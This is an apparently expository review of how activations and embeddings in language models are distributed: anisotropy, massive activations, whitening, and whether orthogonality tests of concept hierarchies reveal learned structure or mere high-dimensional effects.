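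*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured effective dimension directly in GPT-2-sized models of width 768. The effective dimension fell to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. These values correspond to typical cosines of 0.32 and 0.12, compared with 0.036 for random vectors of that width.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations for each vocabulary token and measured how far these averages lie from their common centre. The distance was about 0.8 times the length of the centre vector in GPT-2's early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer. If the deviations are perpendicular to the centre and to each other, the average cosine between two tokens' averages is about 0.61 in the early and middle layers and 0.92 at the last layer.

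Cosines between whole texts are harder to interpret. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models. Researchers often represent a text by the average of its token activations, and *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that this raises the cosine as texts get longer. Averaging keeps what the tokens share and cancels much of the rest. If single tokens had an average cosine of 0.5 and otherwise varied independently, averages over 100 tokens would have a cosine of 0.99. Holmström and colleagues compared single tokens, so this effect does not explain their numbers.

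### Massive activations

Some of the unevenness comes from massive activations, where a few coordinates have values far larger than the rest. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that these values are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and occur at particular coordinates, such as 138, 378 and 447 in GPT-2. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that the values are nearly constant and occur mainly at the first token or at delimiters.

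In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of unusually large activations in Qwen3-4B. Up to layer 7, the first token's activation is about as large as any other. At that layer, the normalisation step before the feed-forward block gives the first token an unusually large output. The feed-forward block then amplifies it to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the others, and later layers carry it along with little change. Qwen3-4B adds no special start token, so the first token differs from text to text, but its activation ends up with nearly the same length and direction every time. A model that assigns each token an independent random vector of similar length is therefore wrong about both the length and the direction of this token's activation.

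Massive activations could explain why two components cover almost all the variance in Qwen3-8B. Variance depends on squared length, so a few very long vectors can dominate it. If one token in 30 were a first token, and these tokens all had the same direction and 40 times the usual length, they would account for 98% of the variance. They would hardly affect the average cosine, because cosine ignores length and few pairs would include a first token. The other tokens must therefore also share a direction for the average to be 0.99.

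Long vectors can also spoil a correction that subtracts the mean. In the same example, suppose the other tokens have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The mean points along the first token's direction with a length of 40/30, or 1.33. Subtracting it gives every ordinary token the same large component in the opposite direction, which raises the average cosine between them from 0 to 0.64. Removing such long tokens, or scaling all vectors to the same length, before computing the mean prevents this.

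### Embeddings differ widely between models

Input embeddings often point much more evenly in all directions than activations do. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the average cosine in the embedding tables of six models. It was 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3, 0.02 in Qwen3-32B, 0.05 in GPT-OSS-120B, 0.06 in Gemma-3-1B, 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M.

Shravan also calls GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times more anisotropic than most of the others because its mean embedding has a length of 22. But the length of the mean also depends on how long the individual embeddings are. With an average cosine of 0.05, it suggests they have lengths of around 100, so the component they have in common is only a small part of each.

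Given these figures, the approximate 1/d trend that Liu and colleagues measured does not hold for the raw vectors of SmolLM2-135M or Llama-3.2-1B. An average squared cosine can't be smaller than the square of the average cosine. That minimum is 0.20 for SmolLM2-135M, which is 117 times 1/d, and about 35 times 1/d for Llama-3.2-1B. Both models use the same table for embeddings and unembeddings, so the comparison is direct. Liu and colleagues tested other model families, and their trend may hold in these two models after centring.

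### What subtracting the mean repairs

Suppose that every activation has length 1 and is the sum of a shared vector m, with squared length 0.85, and an individual random part e_i, with squared length 0.15 and perpendicular to m. The cosine between two activations is

(m + e_i) · (m + e_j) = 0.85 + e_i · e_j.

At d = 4,096, the last term has a standard deviation of 0.15/64, or about 0.002, so nearly every pair has a cosine between 0.845 and 0.855. Subtracting m leaves e_i and e_j, whose cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/64, so they are as close to orthogonal as random vectors of this dimension.

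In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that nearly every activation in a late layer of Qwen3-0.6B had a positive cosine with the mean, and that the mean had a cosine of about 0.99 with the strongest axis of the uncentred data. Once they subtracted the mean, the values followed a bell curve much more closely. Their test looked only at individual coordinates, so it does not show that the coordinates are independent or that the vectors spread evenly.

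A network doesn't subtract this mean before it computes. For a layer that multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, this is often harmless, because

Wh = W(h − m) + Wm,

and Wm is the same for every token. It acts as a bias. Theorems about reading features with dot products therefore survive, provided the threshold for each feature can absorb a constant. Where such a theorem also assumes that activations spread evenly, the effective dimension has to replace d in its estimate for a typical pair.

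Subtracting the mean does not repair results that involve products of two activations. An attention score has the form (m + e_i)ᵀA(m + e_j), where m is the mean activation, e_i and e_j are the deviations from it at tokens i and j, and A combines the query and key weights. Token i receives information, and token j is a possible source. Two of the four terms in the expanded product do not involve e_j, so they are the same for every j and cancel when the model converts scores into proportions. The term mᵀAe_j remains, and it favours some source tokens over others whatever token i is. A theorem in which scores depend only on how well two random vectors match omits this term, as well as any clustering of the queries and keys.

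Normalisation corrects this unevenness less than its name suggests. RMSNorm, the version in most current models, divides each activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The division changes an activation's length but not its direction. LayerNorm, the older version, also subtracts the average of the activation's own coordinates, not the average activation over many tokens. The learned weights could shrink a dominant coordinate, but Shi, Wang and colleagues found that the massive activation in Qwen3-4B largely keeps its direction through RMSNorm.

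*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that normalisation turns tokens with massive activations into sparse, nearly constant vectors. Because their length changes, they no longer outweigh other tokens by size, so effective dimension can be much higher just after normalisation than before. Attention and feed-forward blocks take the normalised vectors as input, so measurements taken after normalisation are more relevant to a theorem about those blocks.

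Because normalisation fixes an activation's total length, a large mean also leaves less length for the part that distinguishes tokens. When the shared part takes up 85% of the squared length, the distinguishing part has √0.15, or 0.39, of the total length. At an average cosine of 0.99, it has only 0.1. Noise of a fixed size then does more harm. Cao and colleagues ran into this problem when training with 4-bit numbers, where large values from the mean make rounding coarser for everything else. They rounded the mean and the remainder separately, then added both contributions to the result. This reduced the extra loss from 4-bit training to 1.19%, compared with 2.05% for an Nvidia method that spreads out large values.

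### Uneven activations from well-spread features

Activations can be anisotropic even when the feature directions are nearly orthogonal. Suppose a model has a million random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions. On each token, a different set of 100 features is active at strength 1, and one further feature is always active at strength 24. The squared length of an activation is then about 576 + 100 = 676, and the always-active feature contributes 576 of it. The average cosine between two activations is therefore about 576/676 = 0.85, although the typical cosine between two feature directions is still 0.016.

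In this example, the permanent feature adds about 24/64, or 0.37, to a typical reading. The earlier estimate of √(k/d) doesn't include this, but the addition is the same on every token, so a bias can remove it. If the strength varied between tokens with a standard deviation of 5, the bias would leave noise of only about 5/64, or 0.08.

Effective dimension has the same limitation. A few features with large variance can make it small even when thousands of weaker features point in other directions and remain readable. Holmström and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained classifiers to identify a text's language. In the layers where two components accounted for 98% of the variance, classifiers did no better than chance using only those components but were 96–99% accurate using only the remaining directions.

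Isotropic activations don't imply that features are incoherent either. If features came in nearly identical pairs and the pairs were evenly spread, the activations could be isotropic even though each feature had a cosine of 0.9 with its partner. Researchers have to measure the feature directions to determine whether they are incoherent, and whitening the activations is no substitute.

### How training produces the unevenness

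One cause of anisotropy in embeddings is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Biś and colleagues that embeddings are nearly isotropic around their centre, so most of the anisotropy comes from a shift they all share. According to the paper, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) traced this shift to Adam, the standard optimiser, acting on the unembeddings.

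The mean unembedding can drift under Adam but not under plain gradient descent. If the model assigns probability p_i to token i and the final activation is h, the gradient for that token's unembedding is (p_i − y_i)h, where y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the y_i both add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero over the vocabulary, and so do the updates in plain gradient descent. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the size of its past gradients, which differs between common and rare tokens, so its updates don't cancel.

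Cao and colleagues found that the shared component grew over training, most of all in early and middle layers. Attention and feed-forward blocks both amplified it at first, and later the feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the amplification.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compares the main directions of the activations at several stages of training with the gradients. These directions contained an unusually large part of the gradient, and a larger share of its unevenness than an equal number of control directions. Training gradients therefore appear to be concentrated along directions the activations already use. That could reinforce an initial imbalance, but the comparison does not establish that it causes one. The paper also cites work that attributes anisotropy to self-attention itself.

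### Defect, by-product or useful structure

In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) describe a long-running disagreement about anisotropy. Many researchers consider it a defect that wastes capacity and hides distinctions between words, and have tried to suppress it. Others see it as a natural and possibly beneficial result of gradient descent.

The clearest evidence that anisotropy is a defect comes from its effect on measurements. Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few coordinates can make cosine similarity uninformative, but setting those coordinates to zero did not change the models' predictions in proportion to their effect on the cosine. Holmström and colleagues likewise found that anisotropy distorted some measures of how languages share representations. The two model families that transferred skills best between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic.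 This comparison covers only five families, which differ in many other ways, but it is evidence against anisotropy being a serious handicap.

Roh and colleagues argue that extreme coordinates are useful to the model. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer of Qwen3-8B and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When they zeroed the coordinate whose loss lowered accuracy most in each subject, average accuracy fell from 73.3% to 22.0%, about the level of guessing. The model clearly depends on such a coordinate, but the drop does not show that the coordinate carries information about the question, because zeroing it also removes any constant value that later layers rely on. Fixing the coordinate at its average value would test this better.

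Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, give different evidence that anisotropy is useful. They followed the final token of multiple-choice questions through five models and found that IsoScore rose through the early layers, then dropped abruptly at the point where the activations separated into clusters by answer. In Qwen3-8B, they could correctly decode the answer to 33% of one benchmark's questions at layer 23 and 96% at layer 24. Across models and prompts, steeper drops correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.84), and making the activations more isotropic after the drop reduced accuracy.

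The clusters probably explain most of this result. The centres of four answer clusters span at most three dimensions, so effective dimension must fall once the differences between answers dominate the variance. Restoring isotropy also weakens those differences, so the experiment is good evidence that the model needs the clusters but much weaker evidence that it benefits from anisotropy in general. IsoScore also doesn't depend on the mean, so the experiment doesn't test whether the large shared component is useful.

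Oskin's experiments suggest that a model can perform well with a wide range of effective dimensions. His standard models used about 25 in the first phase of their computation. Training every layer to point towards the output vocabulary cut this to 14, while inserting a fixed rotation partway through the network roughly doubled the standard figure. The successfully trained models of each kind performed about as well as the standard ones on the same language benchmarks. By the formula above, their typical cosines would range from 0.27 to 0.14. All of these models had about 125 million parameters, and larger ones may perform well only over a narrower range.

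## What a test of orthogonality shows

When two concepts have orthogonal directions in a language model, researchers sometimes infer that the model represents them separately. But unrelated random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal too, so a small cosine isn't enough to support the inference. A dispute over two papers from the University of Chicago shows how much of such a result can come from high dimension, the measurement method and the statistics of text.

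### Why the angles depend on a choice

A model scores each possible next token y after a text x by the dot product λ(x) · γ(y), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's unembedding. Suppose that someone multiplies every unembedding by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A. Then

(A⁻ᵀλ) · (Aγ) = λ · γ,

so every prediction stays the same, but the angles between unembeddings change. The training loss depends only on the predictions and therefore doesn't determine which angles are meaningful.

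Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to choose an inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but the contrasts English–French and English–Russian are not. A causal inner product is a generalised dot product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

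To compute one, they assume that the readings of two separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, learning that a random word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leaves a whole family of inner products. Park and colleagues use the simplest, uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the unembeddings, and say they have no principle that singles it out. It gives the same result as whitening the unembeddings,

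g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean),

and then taking ordinary dot products.

After whitening, the covariance is the identity matrix, so for any two directions u and v, the covariance of the readings u · g and v · g is u · v. Two directions are therefore orthogonal exactly when their readings are uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

Park and colleagues measured 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, gender, capitalisation and language. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the vectors for paired words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but the verb forms overlapped with each other, and so did the language pairs.

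Random vectors would reproduce most of this pattern, since their typical cosine at this width is 0.016. They could also reproduce some of the overlaps. If French–German and French–Spanish use the same French words, both differences contain the same French vectors. For unrelated French, German and Spanish vectors F, G and S of length 1, the cosine between G − F and S − F is 1/(√2 · √2) = 0.5. The overlap between capitalisation and French–German is harder to explain this way. Park and colleagues suggest that it reflects different spelling rules, since German capitalises all nouns.

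### Hierarchies and polytopes

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to the many concepts, such as "is an animal", that have no natural opposite to subtract. Ideally, adding the animal vector to the final activation makes animal words more likely without changing the odds of "cat" against "dog". Every animal word must then have the same dot product with the animal vector. They set this dot product to zero for all other words and chose the vector's length so that its squared length equals the dot product shared by animal words.

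Adding the animal vector should not change the odds of mammals against birds either. From requirements of this kind, Park and colleagues derive several orthogonality relations, including

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0,

where ℓ is the vector of a concept. The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement. A category such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} becomes a polytope, a flat-sided solid with the members' vectors at its corners. Formally, it is their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of these vectors with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1.

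They tested the relations mainly on Gemma-2B, which has a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They took 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, using a direction along which the concept's words have similar projections, far from those of other words. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero.

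### The same pattern in nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on concepts for which the theory should not hold. One set was emotions, where they expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. Another had five categories of about 100 unrelated words each, one beginning with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". They also replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones. In every case the plots looked much like those for animals, and the team concluded that the orthogonality and the polytopes are trivial in high dimensions.

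A nonsense category looks orderly because its own words define the direction along which they are measured. After whitening, the squared length of a token's vector averages 2,048, so the mean of 100 unrelated vectors has a length of about √(2,048/100) = 4.5. The 100 words' readings along this mean also average 4.5, because each word's vector is part of it. Other words have readings around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The 100 words therefore form a separate cluster, although they have nothing in common except being on the same list. A commenter on the critique made a similar point, asking why anyone would expect a different picture when the plotted words also define the axes.

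### What whitening does to a vocabulary

Golechha and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument, which depends on whether the number of tokens k is larger than the width d. In the simpler case, k is at most d and the unembeddings are linearly independent. Let Γ be the matrix with these unembeddings as its columns.

1. Write Γ = USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, S is a diagonal matrix of strengths, and V is a k × k orthogonal matrix.
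2. Whitening makes all the strengths equal. Apart from an overall scale, the new matrix is G = UVᵀ.
3. The dot products between all pairs of tokens are the entries of GᵀG = VUᵀUVᵀ = VVᵀ, which is the identity matrix.

Any two different tokens are now exactly orthogonal, whatever they mean and whatever their original vectors were. (This version omits the subtraction of the mean. Including it gives every pair a cosine of −1/(k − 1), but the theory allows a shift of origin that makes the tokens orthogonal again.)

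Golechha and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a vocabulary of six letters. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and call a a "lant" and b a "nant". With orthogonal token vectors of length 1, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. Then

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The invented hierarchy satisfies the prediction perfectly, as would any other grouping of the letters into nested categories.

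Real models have many more tokens than dimensions. Gemma-2B has 125 per dimension and LLaMA-2 7B about 8. V then has only d columns, so VVᵀ can't be the identity matrix, and Golechha and colleagues fall back on the near-orthogonality of random vectors. That assumes that whitened unembeddings behave like random vectors, but the decomposition gives part of the answer without this assumption. VVᵀ is a projection matrix, so its diagonal entries add up to d, and so do the squares of all its entries. If the whitened vectors have similar lengths, every diagonal entry is about d/k, and the average squared cosine between different tokens is about

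(k − d)/(d(k − 1)).

This is the minimum derived earlier for any set of k vectors in d dimensions. Whitening therefore spreads the tokens as evenly as possible on average, whether the original unembeddings were trained or random. For Gemma-2B, the formula gives a typical cosine of 0.022, the same as for random vectors.

Related words can overlap strongly even when the average overlap is low, as with the earlier clusters of features. Whitening therefore explains why most unrelated concepts look orthogonal, but not how a parent concept and its child are related geometrically.

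The polytope result is informative only if words not used to estimate the corners also lie near the corner for their category. Any four vectors in general position are the corners of a tetrahedron, so the vectors for four animal categories will form one, and so will the vectors for four nonsense lists. Other vectors will almost never fall inside it, because a tetrahedron is three-dimensional and has zero volume in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Even a hull that extends in all d dimensions would need exponentially many corners in d to be likely to contain a new random vector.

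### The reply and its controls

The lead author, Park, replied in a comment that the critics had never estimated a vector for joy in their plot of joy and sadness. When he estimated one from their word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors of this width. The two vectors are therefore neither opposite nor as close to orthogonal as random vectors would be. The positive sign is plausible because both lists contain emotion words.

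Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the published version of the 2024 paper includes three.

One control pairs each concept with a randomly chosen parent. The cosine is then far from zero, which Park takes as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the result for true parents. But subtracting an unrelated parent gives a cosine far from zero even for random vectors. If p and c are orthogonal vectors of equal length, then p · (c − p) = −‖p‖², and the cosine between p and c − p is −1/√2, or −0.71. This control therefore can't distinguish Gemma from a set of random vectors.

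A second control shuffles the unembeddings among the tokens. The words under "mammal" are still a subset of those under "animal", but their vectors are now unrelated to their meanings. The parent–child orthogonality remains, for the same reason as in the six-letter example. If each concept vector is the average of unrelated word vectors, and the parent has N words, the dot product of parent and child is about d/N. The parent's squared length is also about d/N, so the parent's dot product with the difference between child and parent is about zero. The original test could therefore have succeeded for any nested lists of words.

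The third control removes the nesting by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of the words. The cosine stays near zero for Gemma but moves to about −0.2 for the shuffled unembeddings. Park and colleagues point out that −0.2 is large for a cosine in so many dimensions.

A random-vector calculation reproduces this number. Parent and child now share fewer words, but each average also has fewer terms, so their expected dot product is still d/N. The parent's squared length rises to d/(0.7N), because averaging over fewer words leaves more noise. Subtracting this squared length from the dot product gives −0.43d/N. If the parent has two to three times as many words as the child, the cosine is between −0.24 and −0.19. So the negative value is sampling noise. It does not appear in Gemma because the words of a real concept share a component that is large compared with the noise.

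The table compares these results with what random vectors would give. In the last two rows, held-out words are words not used to estimate a concept's vector, and siblings are concepts with the same parent.

| Measurement | Random vectors (calculated) | Gemma-2B, shuffled | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of parent with child minus parent, all words | 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same, separate 70% samples | About −0.2 | About −0.2 | Near 0 |
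| The same, unrelated parent | About −0.7 | Not reported | Far from 0 |
| Reading of held-out words (1 = as predicted) | 0 | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Cosine between siblings | Near 0 | Near 0 | Clearly positive |

The last two rows are the best evidence of learned structure, and neither measures orthogonality between concepts. The held-out test shows that a concept's words share a direction. The overlap between siblings such as mammal and bird shows that related concepts lie closer together than random vectors would. Park and colleagues say their theory predicts this overlap because both vectors contain the animal vector, but the orthogonality relations alone don't require it. In the six-letter example, "lant" and "nant" satisfy all of those relations and are still perpendicular.

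The near-zero value for separate samples is weaker support for the theory than it looks. If a parent's vector were the size-weighted average of its children's vectors, the weighted differences between children and parent would add up to zero, and so would their dot products with the parent. The average cosine would then be close to zero almost automatically. The theory makes a stronger prediction, that the value is near zero for each child. The actual estimator doesn't take simple averages, so this objection applies only approximately.

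Park and colleagues also added concept directions to the final activation. A step from plant towards animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.1. The same step changed the log-odds between mammal and reptile words by an average of only −0.06, but the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.2, enough to change the odds of a typical pair by a factor of about three. A random direction of length 1 in whitened coordinates would also have an average effect of zero, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, so the mammal–reptile result is no better than chance. The average change of 5.1 would be convincing only if it were measured on words that weren't used to estimate the direction, because two arbitrary lists of 100 words would differ by about 6.4 along a direction fitted to them.

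### Word co-occurrence is enough

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the hierarchy with the same approach that Karkada and colleagues used for the circle of months. They found that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. Their co-occurrence score, a close relative of pointwise mutual information, falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve was

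1.967 · e^(−1.235 × distance),

so each step reduces the score by about 71%.

The score matrix's main eigenvectors again determine the embeddings. To see why they follow the tree, suppose every animal is assigned +1 and every plant −1. Multiplying these values by the matrix gives each word the sum of its scores with all animals minus the sum of its scores with all plants. An animal word gets a positive total because other animals are closer to it than plants are, a plant word gets a negative one, and "organism", equally distant from both, gets zero. The multiplication therefore preserves the contrast between animals and plants. Nava and Wyart prove that, in a symmetrical tree, the broadest split has the largest eigenvalue of all the splits, followed by finer ones such as birds against fish.

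The test used up to 5,000 small trees sampled for each root word in WordNet. The main directions of both word2vec embeddings and Gemma-2B's unembeddings matched the predicted ones much better than they did after shuffling. This was true with and without whitening, so whitening did not create the hierarchical structure.

Nava and Wyart then built embeddings from the fitted exponential curve alone and ran the parent–child test with separate 70% samples. The cosines were again close to zero, but not exactly zero, even though this model has no noise. So a model of word statistics that doesn't require orthogonality passes the test about as well as Gemma does.

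This removes the need for a special mechanism, but it is not evidence that Gemma lacks one. Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that function does not drive the arrangement. Their theory applies directly to word2vec-style embeddings and leaves out ambiguous words, and they say that extending it to transformer training is still an open problem.

### Why unrelated concepts separate

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive orthogonality from next-token prediction instead. In their model, a text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next token expresses all of them. Take two tokens that differ only in gender, and let Δ be the difference between their unembeddings. After a text with final activation f, the log-odds between the tokens are f · Δ. If gender and language are unrelated, a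 text that also reveals the language, with activation f′, should give the same odds. Then f′ · Δ = f · Δ, and so

(f′ − f) · Δ = 0.

The change in activation that conveys language is orthogonal to the unembedding difference for gender. This does not depend on the choice of inner product, because the transformation by A at the start of this section leaves dot products between activations and unembeddings unchanged.

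Showing that the unembedding differences for gender and language are orthogonal to each other takes a further step. Jiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified part of the training problem, that gradient descent aligns the activation and unembedding directions of the same concept. If the alignment is perfect, the orthogonality carries over to the unembedding differences. They acknowledge that the conditions can fail in real models, where not every combination of concepts has its own token and the alignment is only partial.

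In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, trained models with enough dimensions developed nearly orthogonal directions even for concepts that were statistically dependent. They suggest that the vectors become long, so even a moderate dot product between the vectors for different concepts corresponds to a small cosine. Nearly orthogonal directions are therefore poor evidence that two concepts are unrelated in the training data.

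### Dimension, data or mechanism

Vectors may test as orthogonal because of high dimension alone, because of the statistics of text, or because a mechanism in the model relies on their orthogonality. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

Shuffling the unembeddings and using separate samples tests whether dimension alone can explain orthogonality. It can explain the near-orthogonality of most of the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, but not the parent–child result in Gemma. Shuffling with all words included preserved the parent–child nesting, which showed that the original test was too easy.

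Embeddings built from co-occurrence reproduce the parent–child result, so word statistics are enough to explain it. To show that a mechanism relies on the arrangement, an experiment would have to change the arrangement inside the model and find that later layers make the errors the mechanism implies. Adding vectors to the final activation can't do this, because a given vector changes the log-odds between two tokens by an amount that depends only on their unembeddings and is the same for every text. Park and colleagues note that their whitening method applies only to the final layer and that the geometry of earlier layers is an open question.

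A model could also acquire a hierarchy simply because related words occur together and still compute with it, as with the circle of months.

### Orthogonal directions with dependent readings

The quantities that a model stores along two exactly orthogonal directions can still be statistically dependent, because the angle between the directions doesn't determine how the quantities vary together across tokens or texts.

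For example, when a point is drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1, its coordinates x₁ and x₂ along perpendicular axes are uncorrelated by symmetry. But they are dependent, because the squares of all the coordinates must add up to 1. If x₁ is 0.9, then x₂ can't be larger than √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44. In d dimensions, the correlation between x₁² and x₂² is −1/(d − 1), which is only −0.00024 at d = 4,096. The dependence between any two coordinates is then negligible, even though the squares of all 4,096 must still add up to exactly 1. Real models that use RMSNorm have the same kind of constraint, because RMSNorm puts every activation on a sphere of fixed radius before applying its learned weights.

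A correlated Gaussian shows a much stronger dependence between two readings. Let x and y each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The two axes are perpendicular, but if x is 2, then y averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.6. The directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are also perpendicular, and the readings along them are independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The angle is 90° in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the readings are independent.

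After whitening, orthogonal directions have uncorrelated readings, but uncorrelated readings can still be dependent. Suppose that 1% of the words in a vocabulary name mammals, another 1% name birds, and two directions detect these groups perfectly. The readings are dependent because no word belongs to both groups. Yet their correlation is only −0.01, and after whitening the cosine between the directions is also −0.01. A test of orthogonality can therefore barely distinguish rare categories that exclude each other from unrelated ones.

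The correlation is also zero only over the distribution used for the whitening. Park and colleagues drew words uniformly from the vocabulary, so common and rare words counted equally, and they note that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text. If French passages in the training data were mostly about men, the readings for language and gender could be correlated across those passages even though their directions were orthogonal after whitening. Researchers have also found orthogonal directions in language models where intervening on one affects the other.

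## Whether synthetic activations with matched statistics behave like real ones

A matched Gaussian reproduces the mean and covariance of real activations but no other structure, so readings that are uncorrelated in it are also independent. The missing structure makes no difference for some questions, but for others a network responds quite differently to the synthetic activations than to real ones.

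### Why a matched Gaussian can give the right error

Many theorems about high-dimensional learning assume Gaussian data, but their formulas often predict the errors on other data too. In these cases, replacing the data with a matched Gaussian leaves the training and test errors unchanged in the limit of many dimensions. This property is called Gaussian universality.

A linear model depends on a data point x only through the projection θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, where θ holds the model's weights. By the central limit theorem, this projection is close to Gaussian if many coordinates make small contributions that aren't too dependent on each other. For fixed weights, its mean and variance depend only on the mean and covariance of x.

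A standard proof replaces the variables one at a time. In the simplest case, S = (x₁ + … + x_n)/√n is a sum of independent terms with mean 0 and variance 1, and f is a smooth function of S. Write R for the sum without its first term. Then

f(R + x₁/√n) = f(R) + f′(R) x₁/√n + f″(R) x₁²/2n + a remainder of order n^(−3/2).

If we replace x₁ with a Gaussian number that has the same mean and variance, the first three terms keep the same average, so the average of f changes only by order n^(−3/2). After all n replacements, the average of f has changed by at most order n × n^(−3/2) = 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows.

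In a learning problem, the same argument replaces one data point (one row of the data matrix) at a time and tracks the smallest loss the model can reach. It works only if each data point has little influence on the fitted weights and its projection onto weights fitted without it is nearly Gaussian. The argument can therefore fail if the weights line up with a direction along which the data are visibly non-Gaussian.

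### A target that ignores the clusters and one that follows them

*Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) examines where universality breaks down. The data form several Gaussian clusters. Each label depends on the point's projection onto a target vector, plus noise, and a model learns the labels from n data points in d dimensions.

Universality holds if all the clusters have the same covariance, the target vector is unrelated to their centres, and the loss and labels meet some symmetry conditions. The errors are then the same as for a single Gaussian, however far apart the clusters are. Pesce and colleagues derived their formulas with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, but did not fully prove them.

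Researchers tested the Gaussian predictions on standard image datasets of digits, clothing and everyday objects. They passed the images through a layer of random weights and created labels from a random target vector. Both the training and test errors matched the predictions. When they used raw images or certain other transformations instead of the random layer, the training error still matched, but the test error clearly did not.

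The match in training error is weak evidence that images resemble a Gaussian. With n data points, fewer dimensions d, and no penalty on the weights, a least-squares fit absorbs exactly d of the n dimensions of the noise. The expected training error is then the noise variance times (1 − d/n) for any data whose coordinates are linearly independent, whether or not the data resemble a Gaussian. The test error, however, can depend on the distribution of the data.

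To show a case where the Gaussian prediction fails, Pesce and colleagues drew 600 data points from two clusters centred at +μ and −μ in 500 dimensions. They then gradually turned the target vector towards μ, so that the labels increasingly followed the clusters. Even a small alignment made the training error differ from the Gaussian prediction, both in ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and in logistic regression (which predicts yes-or-no labels).

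The ridge result is not a failure of a matched Gaussian in the sense used here, because the Gaussian in the ridge formula has the covariance of a single cluster and omits the variance that the gap between the clusters adds along μ. A Gaussian with the total covariance would give the same ridge errors in high dimension. Mixing the data points by a rotation changes neither the squared loss nor the statistics of the Gaussian noise. The list of cluster memberships (+1s and −1s) therefore affects the errors only through its sum of squares, which is nearly the same for a list of standard Gaussian numbers.

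Yes-or-no labels can have different error rates on real and synthetic activations even when the statistics match. Suppose the readings along μ centre on +2 in one cluster and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. About 6% of readings fall within 0.5 of zero, where a label is easiest to get wrong, compared with 18% in a Gaussian with the same total variance.

Random targets make theorems easier to prove, but they are unlike most of what researchers look for in a language model. A probe that detects French text, for example, probably uses a direction that separates clusters of activations.

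### A Gaussian equivalent of attention

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention*, prove a universality theorem for attention itself. Let S_ij be the score between the query of token i and the key of token j. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, so that the weights from each token add up to 1. The theorem replaces each softmax weight with

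(1 + βS_ij + √(e^(β²) − 1 − β²) · W_ij)/n,

where n is the number of tokens, W_ij is independent Gaussian noise and β, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply softmax favours high scores.

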